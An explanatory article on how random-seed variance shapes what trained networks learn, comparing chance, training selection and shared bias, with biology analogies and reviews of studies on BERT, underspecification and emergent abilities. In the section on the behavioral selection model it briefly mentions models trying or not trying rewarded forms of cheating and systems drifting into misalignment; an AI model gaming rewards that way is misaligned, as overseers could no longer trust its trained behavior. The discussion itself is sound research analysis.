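# Random-seed variance and chance as the default explanation of what trained networks learn

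## What does it mean to treat chance as the default explanation of a learned behavior?

Random-seed variance is the variation in behavior among neural networks that have the same training data, design and settings but differ in the random choices made during training. Those choices usually follow from a single number, the random seed. Two networks with different seeds can score nearly the same in training and still act differently in a situation that training did not include. What training rewarded therefore does not fully explain that behavior.

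Treating chance as the default explanation means that anyone who says a network pursues some goal because training favored it must provide evidence that training did so. Until they do, the behavior is attributed to chance. One can accept this rule about who must provide evidence without believing that most learned traits are accidents. Evolutionary biologists have argued over a similar problem for about a century. A trait may be common because it helped its bearers or because its bearers happened to breed more, and the two histories can leave much the same result.

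### How training works, and what the seed fixes

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training begins with random weights. A program runs a small batch of examples through the network and computes the loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones. It then adjusts every weight slightly to lower the loss on that batch, and moves on to the next batch. In reinforcement learning, the network takes actions and receives a numerical reward, and the updates make the rewarded actions more likely. One complete training is called a run.

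The "random" numbers in a training run come from a deterministic calculation whose output looks random. The seed sets where the calculation starts, so the same seed gives the same sequence. *Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms* (2022) explains that this sequence determines the starting weights and the order of the training data in each pass. In some networks, it also determines which internal outputs are set to zero during training. Image classifiers are often also trained on randomly altered pictures. Replicate runs keep the data, architecture and settings the same and vary only chance factors like these.

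Some variation remains even when the seed is fixed. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2018), a page in the manual of a widely used training library, warns that identical seeds may still give different results on different machines. Some chip operations also give slightly different results each time they run. In one test in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021), this changed one operation's output by 0.003%. Developers cannot control this variation with a seed, but they can switch it off, which reduces speed by roughly 15%.

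How much each source matters depends on the setup. *The FID Lottery* (2026) retrained image generators and compared the spread in a standard score of image quality. Varying only the training method's noise produced 77% of the spread seen when everything varied, compared with 67% for the starting weights alone and 51% for the data order alone. Another 24 runs held all three fixed and showed that the remaining hardware noise was not the main driver. The sources' effects overlap, since the combined spread would have been 14% larger if they had acted independently. An earlier study of image classifiers, *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023), found a training regime in which any one source alone produced the full variance. Attributing a result to the seed therefore does not necessarily identify a single source of chance, since several can each be enough.

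### What the training objective leaves open

The loss depends only on the network's outputs on the training inputs, so two networks that give the same outputs on all of those inputs have the same loss, however differently they respond to other inputs. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) cite two well-known cases. In one, a game-playing agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that always lay at the right end of the level, and the agent learned to run right. In the other, a pneumonia classifier learned to recognize which hospital had taken an X-ray.

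A network's in-distribution behavior is what it does on the kinds of input its training data contained, and its out-of-distribution behavior is what it does on other kinds, such as a level with the coin on the left. Developers normally test a network on examples held back from training, but these usually come from the same source as the training data. D'Amour and Heller (2021), in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, use the term underspecification for the condition in which many distinct solutions can pass such a test. Arbitrary details such as the seed may then determine which solution a developer gets. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), starting weights and data order had no effect on in-distribution accuracy, but both changed out-of-distribution behavior to a similar degree.

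The same gap exists for goals. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, an essay on predicting AI motivations, notes that near-identical behavior in training can come from different motivations, which can lead to radically different outcomes after release.

### Snails, urns and genetic drift

The land snail *Cepaea nemoralis* has a yellow, pink or brown shell with up to five bands. Yellow is the most common color in some populations, and pink or brown in others. The obvious Darwinian explanation is that each color does best where it is common. In 1950 the Oxford biologists Arthur Cain and Philip Sheppard argued for this explanation using data from 25 localities in southern England, where they found a higher proportion of yellow snails on greener ground. They proposed that thrushes, which hunt snails by sight and crack the shells on stones, eat more of the snails that stand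 out. Sheppard found fewer yellow shells among the broken ones in greener seasons, as expected if yellow snails are harder to see against green.

The rival explanation was genetic drift, which is change in a population caused by sampling that ignores the differences between the variants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Genetic Drift* illustrates it with a blindfolded person drawing colored balls from an urn, an example used by the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky and, before him, by Dubinin and Romaschoff. A large sample will have nearly the same mix of colors as the urn, while a small one may not. If half the balls in a big urn are yellow, the share of yellow in a sample of N balls has a standard deviation of √(0.25/N), which is about 16 percentage points for 10 balls and 1.6 for 1,000. If each sample sets the proportions for the next urn, the mix will change randomly from one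 urn to the next, and a color can eventually disappear even though the draws never favored any color.

The French biologist Maxime Lamotte looked for the effect of drift in more than 900 snail colonies. *Distinguishing Drift and Selection Empirically*, by the philosopher Roberta Millstein, reconstructs his argument. Lamotte agreed that habitat mattered, since colonies around Paris averaged 80% yellow snails in dry sunny meadows and 47% in damp shaded woods. But single colonies ranged from 49% to 100% in the meadows and from 22% to 95% in the woods, so habitat was a poor predictor of any one colony's makeup. Drift should also make small colonies vary more than large ones, and Lamotte found that they did. The variance was 0.053 among the small colonies and 0.029 among the large, a difference that selection by habitat alone gives no reason to expect.

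Cain and Sheppard were not persuaded. Cain had already written that undiscovered selection might account for any variation that selection did not seem to explain. But when Cain and John Currey surveyed English colonies more widely in 1963, the earlier correlations with habitat did not hold up. Later biologists argued that eight processes, including drift, were at work in these snails. *Shell colour, temperature, (micro)habitat structure and predator pressure affect the behaviour* still stated in 2018 that "often no simple answer can be given."

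Part of the trouble was the word "drift" itself. In 1984 the philosopher John Beatty defined drift as indiscriminate sampling, meaning sampling without regard to physical differences, in contrast to the discriminate sampling of natural selection. Beatty then raised a problem for his own distinction, which is that it's unclear whether to call it selection or drift when fitter organisms leave fewer offspring through bad luck. Millstein replied in 2002 that selection and drift are different processes and should not be defined by their results. Heritable differences are causally relevant to who reproduces in selection but not in drift, so an unlikely result of selection is still selection. Robert Brandon disagreed, holding that there is one sampling process and that drift is any departure from the expected result due to sampling error. Millstein's version is more useful for neural networks because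 it separates the spread of results across runs, which anyone can measure, from the cause of the spread, which takes further argument to establish.

### Why seed variance is only drift-like

A random number generator picks the starting weights and shuffles the data independently of how the finished network will behave. This step is indiscriminate sampling in Beatty's sense. Drawing new starting weights resembles the founding of a snail colony by whichever snails happen to arrive, which biologists commonly count as drift.

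The resemblance to drift is limited, because a run has no population of competing networks and no offspring. More importantly, the updates that follow the random draws are not indiscriminate, since each one lowers the loss on its batch. Two runs can therefore end up apart because the same pressure acted on different starting points. Millstein's definition would class that later part of training as selection, even if chance had supplied the starting points. The model's state when reinforcement learning begins is also a starting point, and Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* uses a small simulation to explore its influence. Lasting differences in behavior across seeds also require several solutions that score about equally well. The spread across seeds is at most "drift-like", because it combines indiscriminate draws, different starting points and a choice of good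 solutions.

Writers on AI safety also use "drift" to mean change over time in a single system. In *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal ask whether an initially well-behaved system will go wrong as developers keep modifying it. Seed variance, by contrast, is a difference between systems trained with the same recipe.

### Three explanations of one trait

Suppose a developer uses reinforcement learning to train a warehouse robot to carry parcels to a loading dock. In every training warehouse, a blue lamp marks the dock, and the dock happens to lie along the longest wall. The robot delivers reliably in these warehouses. In a new building where the lamp hangs away from the longest wall, the robot takes its parcels to the wall.

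Perhaps the lamp sometimes failed during training. When it did, a robot that steered by the wall would have kept delivering and earning reward, while one that steered by the lamp would have got lost. This is an example of directional selection, which is training pressure that favors one behavior over the alternatives because it lowers the loss or earns more reward. An explanation based on directional selection is called an adaptive story.

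Or perhaps the lamp never failed and both habits earned the same reward, but the robot's camera was so coarse that the wall filled half the picture and the lamp only a pixel or two. Run after run would then produce a wall-seeking robot. This is shared bias, a tendency that all runs get from their common architecture, data or starting model rather than from the reward.

Another possibility is that the camera was fine, and the wall happened to affect the steering slightly more than the lamp did in this run's starting weights. Early deliveries then strengthened the wall's influence. With another seed, the robot would have followed the lamp. This kind of dependence on accidents of the run is called contingency.

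To get a lamp-following robot, a developer would have to mend the lamp if the explanation is selection, fit a better camera if it is bias, or just train again with a new seed if it is chance. The explanations can also combine. If 80 runs in 100 ended at the wall although both habits earned equal reward, a shared bias would explain why most runs ended there, and chance would explain why this robot was among the 80. The line between selection and bias is not perfectly sharp, because a coarse camera may let the wall habit develop sooner, and during that stretch of training the wall habit does earn more reward.

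Shared bias is the easiest of these to overlook, because it produces uniform results that people tend to read as a sign of selection. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) describes a mathematical setting in which the size of this bias can be calculated. It uses singular learning theory, which studies an idealized learner that weighs every possible setting of the parameters by how well it fits the data. If two solutions have equal loss on n training examples, the odds in favor of the simpler one are, to leading order, n raised to the power of the difference in λ, a measure of a solution's complexity. With 10,000 examples and a difference of one half, the odds are 100 to 1. When n is small, the simpler solution can be favored even if its loss is somewhat higher. Actual training may not follow this ideal, so the figure illustrates the mechanism and is not an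 estimate for any real network.

Current writing about the goals of AI systems gives these explanations unequal attention. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* predicts an AI's motivations from how much each one leads to behavior that training reinforces, and from "implicit priors", such as a pull toward simplicity or the habits of the pretrained model. Most of these priors are shared biases in the present sense. According to the essay, selection does not always determine the outcome, since many models probably finish reinforcement learning without ever trying certain forms of cheating that would have been rewarded. But the essay gives only one parenthetical sentence to the path of a particular training run, where chance would enter.

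A developer who can repeat a training run many times can see how often a behavior appears. This is rarely possible for the large language models whose goals people most want to understand. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pre-training, the first and broadest stage of their training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Anyone explaining such a model's behavior therefore usually has one run to examine and must start from some default assumption. Many biologists treat genetic drift as the default and require proof of selection. The question is whether chance should likewise be the default for trained networks, or whether it should be selection, shared bias or no explanation at all.

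## How differently do networks generalize when only the seed changes?

Chance can rival selection as an explanation only if repeated training runs turn out noticeably different. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) looked for such differences in BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. Researchers usually adapted BERT to a task by fine-tuning it, which means training the finished model further on a smaller set of examples. McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned 100 copies in the same way and compared them.

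### One hundred copies of BERT

The task was natural language inference, in which the model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "You outwitted me" contradicts "You have never outwitted me". All 100 copies started from the same pretrained BERT and trained on the same dataset, MNLI. They differed only in the starting weights of a small classifier added on top and in the order of the training examples.

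The copies all scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on held-back examples from MNLI, and they tended to make the same mistakes. On average, two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the 9,815 examples, and all 100 copies got the same 526 examples wrong.

The copies were then tested on HANS, which contains sentence pairs on which certain shortcuts fail. One shortcut is to assume that a premise implies any hypothesis built from its words. This works for "The secretaries saw the scientists and the actors", which implies "The secretaries saw the actors". It fails when the subject and object are swapped, since "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". A copy that always used the shortcut would get every swapped pair wrong. Random guessing would get half of them right, because HANS has only two possible answers, "implies" and "does not imply".

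On the swaps, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%, with an average of 19% and a standard deviation of 17 percentage points. Accuracy varied about as much, from 4% to 76%, on sentences with an extra phrase, such as "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors", which does not imply "The doctors saw the manager".

Every copy learned the shortcut to some degree, whatever its seed. Each scored at least 93% on all three groups of sentences where the shortcut gives the right answer. On passive sentences, no copy scored above 4%, so they all almost always treated "The senators were helped by the managers" as implying "The senators helped the managers". Even on the swaps, the average copy did much worse than guessing. The seed affected how far each copy departed from the shortcut on particular kinds of sentence. Chance can explain those departures, but not why every copy learned the shortcut.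 Perhaps the shortcut lowered the loss on MNLI, or BERT's design and pretraining favored it.

McCoy, Min and Linzen suggest that the loss has many low points that attract the network equally, so the starting weights and data order determine which one it reaches. Their experiment did not test this directly. They also expected that repeating BERT's pretraining with new seeds would produce more variation, since their 100 copies shared nearly all of their starting weights.

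Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, varied the pretraining seed in much smaller networks. They pretrained 278 networks on statements about the geometry of 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two cities. They then fine-tuned each network to work out the angle between two lines, each joining a pair of cities. In each fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The out-of-distribution test mixed cities from both groups.

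The final pretraining losses all fell within a 5% band, but accuracy on the mixed test ranged from 7% to 50%. Only 15 networks reached 30%. Choosing by pretraining loss would have missed most of them, since the 27 networks with the lowest loss included just two of the 15. Accuracy after fine-tuning on new examples of the familiar kind was no better a guide. The median was 89%, and networks that failed the mixed test did as well on these examples as networks that passed. When Yang and Park fine-tuned seven of the pretrained networks again with 14 seeds each, the scores mostly varied much less than they had between pretraining seeds. In an artificial world of cities, at least, this fits what McCoy, Min and Linzen expected.

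Some evidence also comes from real language models. Pythia, a family of openly available models, includes ten pretraining runs each for a model with 160 million parameters and one with 410 million. Yang and Park fine-tuned these on facts about invented people and places, then asked questions that required combining two facts. Accuracy ranged from 21% to 32% across seeds of the smaller model and from 30% to 54% across seeds of the larger one.

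### Underspecification and stress tests

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022) looked for the same pattern across many applications. They formally define a "pipeline" (the full procedure of training and validating a predictor) as underspecified if it could produce many different predictors that do equally well on the test.

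Whether a pipeline counts as underspecified therefore depends on the test. All 100 copies of BERT pass the ordinary MNLI test, but most would fail if they also had to score at least 50% on the swaps. Even when a pipeline meets the definition, only further tests can show whether its predictors differ in any way that matters.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a structural mismatch between the training data and the setting where people use the model. The pneumonia classifier that recognized hospitals could be a case of either. If every seed produces a classifier that relies on the hospital, the problem is a structural mismatch, and a new seed will not help. If some seeds produce a classifier that relies on signs of disease and scores equally well on the ordinary test, the pipeline is underspecified. Someone with only one trained network cannot tell these cases apart.

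D'Amour and Heller trained sets of models with the same pipeline, varying only the seed, and checked that their ordinary scores were practically equal. They then ran stress tests, which measure something developers care about that the ordinary score does not capture. In one experiment, they trained 50 image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and tested them on versions of the photographs with added blur, pixelation or changes in contrast and brightness. Accuracy on some of these tests varied by orders of magnitude more than on the clean photographs. A larger model pretrained on 300 million images showed a similar pattern when only the fine-tuning seed varied. A network's accuracy on one kind of damage, such as blur, was also a poor guide to its accuracy on another, such as pixelation.

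The medical tests used research models intended as precursors to clinical tools. One set detected diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. On images from a type of camera absent from training, performance varied more across seeds than a developer would have expected from the ordinary test. Another set identified skin conditions. Overall accuracy was stable across seeds, but accuracy for particular skin types varied. A hospital that looked only at overall accuracy would have no reason to prefer one of these models over another, although the choice could matter to some of its patients.

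The seed also affected what models relied on. In language tasks, it changed how much a model used correlations between gender and occupation. In models that predict acute kidney injury from health records, it changed the balance between physiological signals and signals of how the hospital operates. These cases are closer to the question of learned goals than image blur is, because they concern which of several usable cues a network came to depend on.

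### Are lucky seeds really better?

Keller Jordan's *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* gives the main reason for caution, which is that a test set is a limited sample, so two equally good networks can get different scores on it. Jordan trained the same image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. With full-length training, the networks averaged 94.42% accuracy on the 10,000 test pictures. The best and worst scores differed by 1.4 percentage points, and anyone searching through the seeds could find one that scored above 95%.

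Jordan split the test pictures into two halves to check whether the highest-scoring seeds had produced better networks. The quarter of runs that scored best on one half beat the average on the other by only 0.02 points. The best network on the first half did no better than average on the second, so picking the winning seed would have gained nothing on new pictures of the same kind.

Jordan's explanation is that a network's errors on different test pictures are independent. About 36.2% of the networks classified one particular picture correctly, and 60.7% did so for another. If these results were independent, 0.362 × 0.607, or 21.97%, of the networks should get both right. The actual share was 21.83%. Of nearly 50 million pairs of test pictures, only five departed from this rule by two percentage points or more. Scores therefore vary between networks much as the number of heads varies when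 the same 10,000 biased coins, one for each picture, are tossed repeatedly.

The argument also gives a way to measure how much real difference remains. Let εᵢ be the share of runs that get picture i wrong, and let n be the number of pictures. If errors are independent, the variance of the test error across runs is

(1/n²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ).

If errors on different CIFAR-10 test pictures were independent, the standard deviation in accuracy between seeds would be 0.145 points. The observed figure was 0.149. Any excess variance comes from errors that occur together. Jordan proves that this excess, multiplied by n/(n − 1), where n is the number of test pictures, is an unbiased estimate of the true variance, which is the variance in accuracy over an unlimited supply of similar pictures. Here the excess is 0.149² − 0.145², or about 0.0012, which gives a true standard deviation of roughly 0.03 points.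 The method can also detect larger real differences. After only four passes through the training data, the observed standard deviation was 0.56 points against a prediction of 0.22, which implies a true one of 0.52.

This is a strong argument against choosing a seed by its score on an ordinary test, but it does not show that the networks behave alike. Two networks can make the same number of errors but make them on different pictures. In a longer version of the training, two networks with different seeds still gave different answers on 5.2% of the test pictures.

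Overall accuracy can also hide differences between runs on rare inputs. Suppose one picture in 10,000 is of some rare kind, and half of all runs get every such picture right while the other half get every one wrong. Those pictures would shift a network's accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. The test set would contain about one of them, so there would be no pair of errors to compare.

The result also depends on the test pictures being of the same kind as the training pictures. Jordan trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet and estimated the true standard deviation of their accuracy on several test sets. It was 0.034 points on the ordinary set and 0.071 on a second set other researchers collected to match it. On three sets of a different kind, it was between 0.18 and 0.26. The largest value came from a set of sketches, where the best and worst of 50 runs would on average differ by more than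 a point. Networks that did well on the sketches did no better than others on ObjectNet, another of the three sets. This agrees with what D'Amour and Heller saw with blur and pixelation.

These differences on shifted tests are real but small compared with the 17 points on BERT's swaps. Part of the reason may be that a collection of sketches tests many abilities at once, while the swaps test a single behavior.

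Unstable training is another exception. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on a small dataset. The true standard deviation was 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger, so some seeds of the larger model really were better, even on ordinary test examples.

### Luck that carries over to a second test

Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, repeated Jordan's split-half test on certified robustness instead of accuracy. A network's answer on an image is certifiably robust if a program can prove that no change to the pixels, up to a set size, would alter it. Training for accuracy does not require this property, so networks trained from different seeds can differ in it.

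One study trained ten networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and ten on images of Mars's surface labeled for frost. Training stopped when each network reached a fixed accuracy, 99.4% for digits and 84% for frost. A verification program then had up to five minutes per image to prove each network's robustness on 100 images. Among the digit networks, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points, while the share of images proved robust had a standard deviation of up to 28.9 points.

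Le and Cao then compared each network's results on the first 50 images and the other 50. The table gives their figures and an upper limit on the noise, calculated from those figures. If results on different images were independent, as Jordan found for ordinary errors, the standard deviation could not exceed √(p(1 − p)/100), where p is the average certified share.

| Images | Size of allowed change | Average share certified | Standard deviation across seeds | Most that independent results could produce | Correlation between halves |
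|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 | 3.9 | 0.99 |
| Digits | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 | 5.0 | 0.99 |
| Digits | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 | 4.2 | 0.97 |
| Mars | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 | 4.2 | 0.83 |
| Mars | 0.0005 | 67.5% | 4.9 | 4.7 | 0.42 |
| Mars | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 | 4.9 | 0.31 |
| Mars | 0.0007 | 55.8% | 6.3 | 5.0 | 0.46 |
| Mars | 0.0008 | 48.4% | 6.0 | 5.0 | 0.58 |
| Mars | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 | 4.9 | 0.73 |

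For the digits, the spread is four to six times what independent results could produce, and a network that did well on one half almost always did well on the other, so some seeds did yield more robust networks. For Mars, most spreads are close to the noise ceiling and the correlations between halves are mostly weak, but at the largest allowed change the spread is more than twice the ceiling and the correlation rises to 0.73.

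Le and Cao read the Mars results as a warning that a lucky seed may not stay lucky, and they doubt that more test data would remove the variance. Their doubt is justified for the digits, where little of the variance is noise. For Mars, testing more than 100 images would probably shrink the spread and show how much the networks really differ. With only ten networks, a correlation of 0.31 is compatible with true values from about −0.4 to 0.8, so the Mars data cannot settle whether luck carries over there. Because the verifier has a time limit, a low score can also mean that a network was hard to check rather than fragile.

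### Separating real differences from noise

Anyone who has many runs' answers to the same test questions can apply Jordan's check. In the BERT experiment, it gives very different results for two tests of the same networks. Two copies disagreed on 6.9% of the MNLI examples. If their errors were independent, accuracy would have a standard deviation of at most 0.19 points, and 100 copies would typically span a little under one point. They spanned 1.2, so noise could account for most of the spread on MNLI. On the HANS swaps, accuracy averaged 19% with a standard deviation of 17 points. Independent errors could produce that much variation only if the test had about five sentences, and HANS has far more swaps than that.

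Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, had already traced this kind of instability to errors that occur together. They trained several language models ten times each and split the variance of each score into two parts, one from examples varying independently and the other from examples varying together. The second part was much larger in the unstable tests, including HANS. Adjusted for dataset size, the standard deviation on one numerical reasoning test was 27 times that on MNLI.

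We would expect errors to occur together if a network has either picked up a rule or missed it. This clustering also limits what a score can show. The swaps all have the same grammatical pattern, so a thousand of them are closer to one question repeated than to a thousand separate questions. Such a test measures one habit very precisely but is a poor guide to how well the network handles grammar in general. Testing the same habit with differently built sentences would show how far the difference extends. An average score also cannot show whether copies with middling scores follow a rule part of the time, or whether runs fall into distinct groups.

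Developers who compare training methods using a single run of each cannot separate the effect of the method from the effect of the seed. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a project that had made such comparisons before rerunning one method with new seeds. The variation between runs was roughly twice the usual error bar, which reflects only the limited number of test questions. The project then used the spread across seeds as its null, the range of results to expect when only the seed changes.

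Averaging over several tests makes such comparisons steadier, but it can hide how much seeds differ on a single test. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) studied small classifiers that estimate a language model's uncertainty from its internal activity. Under the largest shift from the training data, the standard deviation across five seeds was 0.10 on one dataset and 0.05 after averaging over three datasets.

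A gap between two seeds might also partly reflect when each run stopped, rather than the seeds themselves. Zhou and colleagues tracked the scores of single runs during training and found large jumps between one saved version of a network and the next on the unstable tests, while the MNLI scores stayed smooth. Testing several saved versions from each run would reveal this effect. Repeating the last stage of training also helps. In Yang and Park's experiment, the clearly good and clearly bad pretrained networks remained so across 14 rounds of fine-tuning, and only the borderline ones changed places.

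## Do the differences between runs fall into distinct rules?

The BERT copies may have scored differently on swapped sentences because each had learned the grammar to a different degree, or because each followed one of a few rules. These explanations are hard to tell apart when the task uses ordinary language, so several research groups have used artificial tasks for which they know the candidate rules in advance.

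### Counting brackets or nesting them

In *Twin Studies of Factors in OOD Generalization*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024) trained networks to label strings of brackets as true or false. In the training data, every true string was properly nested, like "(())()", and every false string had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, like "(()". Two rules fit all of these examples. The counting rule requires only that a string have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from left to right, closing brackets never outnumber opening ones.

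The string "())(" has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, but its third bracket closes nothing, so the counting and nesting rules lead to different labels. The out-of-distribution test consisted of 1,000 strings like this. A network that follows the nesting rule labels them all false and scores 100%, while one that follows the counting rule labels them all true and scores 0%.

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* reports results for 270 transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. All scored at least 99% on familiar strings, but on the test strings their scores had one peak near 0% and a smaller one near 90%. The counting rule fitted 66 of the transformers perfectly, and the nesting rule fitted three. LSTMs, an older design that reads a sequence one symbol at a time, behaved more uniformly. Every LSTM scored above 60% on the test strings, so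 none had learned the counting rule. The training data did not distinguish between the rules for either design, so this uniformity looks like a bias shared by the LSTMs, although they were also larger than any of the transformers.

A third group of 18 transformers scored about 55% because they answered "true" if the first symbol was an opening bracket, and about 55% of the test strings happen to begin with a closing one. Someone who saw only the score might think they had half learned the nesting rule. The networks did not use this first-symbol shortcut on familiar strings, where it would have failed on half of the false examples. The shortcut may be left over from an early stage of training, and later training may have suppressed it only where it caused errors.

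All 18 had a single layer and had trained without weight decay, which steadily shrinks a network's weights. With weight decay, every one-layer network learned to count. Two-layer networks tended to follow the nesting rule, and only 2% scored below 20%. Three-layer networks varied widely. A network's depth, width and weight decay were usually enough to predict whether it would follow the nesting rule. Given only these settings for one network that did and one that did not, a predictor ranked the two correctly 95% of the time.

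Chance still made a large difference between runs with the same settings. Each combination of settings had 15 runs, pairing five sets of starting weights with three data orders. Changing only the starting weights, or only the data order, moved out-of-distribution accuracy by at least 10 percentage points in a plurality of cases. The largest shift from either one was more than 90 points, nearly the full difference in accuracy between the rules.

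A good result in pretraining on city geometry evidently depended on the combination of starting weights and data order, not on the weights alone. Yang and Park took ten of their runs and paired each run's starting weights with every other run's data order. A run's original score had almost no correlation with how its weights did with other orders (−0.12) or how its order did with other weights (0.02). The best run's weights averaged 15% with other data orders, no better than networks that had failed the task. They ran each pairing only once, so they could have missed small effects.

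*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* concludes that networks either follow a rule or don't, rather than following it to varying degrees. This conclusion is fair for the one-layer networks but too strong for the three-layer ones, and most of the networks in the nesting group only approximated the rule.

### Mixed data and split outcomes

English questions contain a similar ambiguity. To turn "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into a question, a speaker moves "does" to the front. That word is both the first helping verb in the sentence and the helping verb of the main clause, so a network could be following either a linear rule or a hierarchical one. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the hierarchical rule gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", and the linear rule gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

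In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained small language models on ambiguous questions and on plain sentences that the models only had to copy. They varied the copied sentences and trained 50 seeds on each mixture. In "center-embedded" sentences, a clause interrupts the main one, as "who doesn't sing" does above. In "right-branching" sentences, the extra clause comes at the end. Every run scored 100% on familiar questions.

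None of the 50 runs learned the hierarchical rule when the data lacked center-embedded sentences. When all of the copied sentences were center-embedded, the runs strongly favored that rule. Making just 1% of the copied sentences right-branching noticeably lowered the odds of learning it, and at 10%, the runs that settled on a rule were divided between the hierarchical and linear rules. With 99% right-branching sentences, the runs consistently learned the linear rule. Without the last 1% of center-embedded sentences, the networks learned neither rule and scored about the 25% expected from guessing.

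Both rules fit the questions in the training data equally well. But the models also had to predict each word of the copied sentences, and Qin and colleagues argue that tracking which verb belongs to which subject helps with this when the sentences are center-embedded. If they are right, training on the copied sentences gave the runs a shared bias in how they handled questions.

Many runs settled on neither rule. Their accuracy on the separating sentences swung up and down during training, while their accuracy on familiar questions stayed perfect. Qin and colleagues measured the swings as

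TV = (1/|T|) Σ |Accₜ − Accₜ₋₁|,

the average change in accuracy between saved versions of the network 2,000 training steps apart. In all of the mixtures they compared this way, the stable runs ended at either 0% or 100%. Less stable runs ended in between, and the two clusters are clear only once those runs are left out.

Leaving out unstable runs can make a pattern look cleaner than it is, but the stable runs could have settled at 60% and none did. A stable run has not always found a general rule. When the copied sentences had fewer than five different grammatical structures, training was stable because the networks memorized. They applied the hierarchical rule to structures like those they had seen and guessed on the rest. Between five and 20 structures, training became unstable, and with 50 or more the runs reliably adopted the hierarchical rule. Whether seeds agree therefore depends on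 how varied the data are as well as on which rule the data suggest.

### Sudden jumps from gradual odds

If runs fall into clusters, a developer who trains one network at each size can mistake a change in the odds of learning an ability for a sudden jump in ability. Researchers have argued for years over "emergent" abilities, which seem to appear abruptly once a language model passes a certain size. Some think the jumps are real thresholds, and others blame scoring methods that give no credit for a nearly correct answer. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) propose in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that each run either acquires the ability or does not, and that size gradually changes the probability that it will.

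In one experiment, researchers trained transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds at each network size. At many sizes, the runs split into two clusters, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly could not. As the networks grew, the most common score jumped from low to high, while the average score and the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually.

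Suppose successful runs score 90%, failed runs score 5%, and the share of runs that succeed rises from 20% to 40%, 60% and 80% over four network sizes. The average score then rises from 22% to 39%, 56% and 73%. A developer with one run per size might see 5%, 5%, 90% and 90%, and report a breakthrough at the third size. Another might see 5%, 90%, 5% and 90%. Using the same seed number at every size would not prevent this, because it produces unrelated starting weights in networks of different sizes. On a task that involved counting up from one number to another, Zhao and colleagues found that scores jumped with size for one seed and rose in nearly a straight line for another.

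Some size thresholds were real. One-layer networks never managed the longer counting sequences, whatever their width or seed, and success at addition rose sharply between two layers and three. But the smallest size at which any run succeeded was well below the size at which most runs did, so a single run at each size would tend to overestimate the threshold.

Zhao and colleagues also replaced the all-or-nothing score with a continuous one, the loss on the worst-predicted symbol in each answer, and the addition runs still formed two groups. Separating the groups also explained why widening the network at first lowered average accuracy in the counting task. The successful runs improved throughout, and the average fell because fewer runs succeeded.

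Zhao and colleagues approximated repeated pretraining of a large language model with Qwen2.5, an openly available model family. They randomized the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer, then trained the model further on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, using 80 seeds for each mixture. When 5% of the data came from MMLU, most copies of the half-billion-parameter model scored near 0%. At 10%, some copies scored near 0% and the rest scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. Above 20%, all copies scored around 25% or higher.

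The copies near 0% failed to give an answer in the required format, so the split reflected one habit more than knowledge of the subjects. A model three times as large showed no such split at 10%, but it had also made five passes through the data instead of two, so size may not be the only reason. The split was not visible in the loss on the training text, whose distribution across the 80 seeds had a single smooth hump.

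### The BERT copies again

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, looked for clusters among the same 100 BERT copies that McCoy, Min and Linzen had trained. They compared the copies' weights as well as their answers. Given two copies with weights A and B, one can build intermediate networks with weights αA + (1 − α)B, for α between 0 and 1. If the loss on ordinary examples bulges upward between the two copies, a barrier separates them. Juneja and colleagues grouped together the copies that had little or no barrier between them.

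The copies fell into two clusters, the smaller containing 12. On ordinary examples, the clusters averaged 84.4% and 83.9% accuracy. On the HANS sentences where relying on shared words gives the wrong answer, the larger cluster averaged 30.1% and the smaller 9.6%, with none of the 12 scoring above about 16%. Copies in the smaller cluster treated a sentence more or less as an unordered set of words. Those in the larger cluster were more sensitive to grammar, but this led them to a different shortcut, treating a sentence as implying any grammatical unit inside it.

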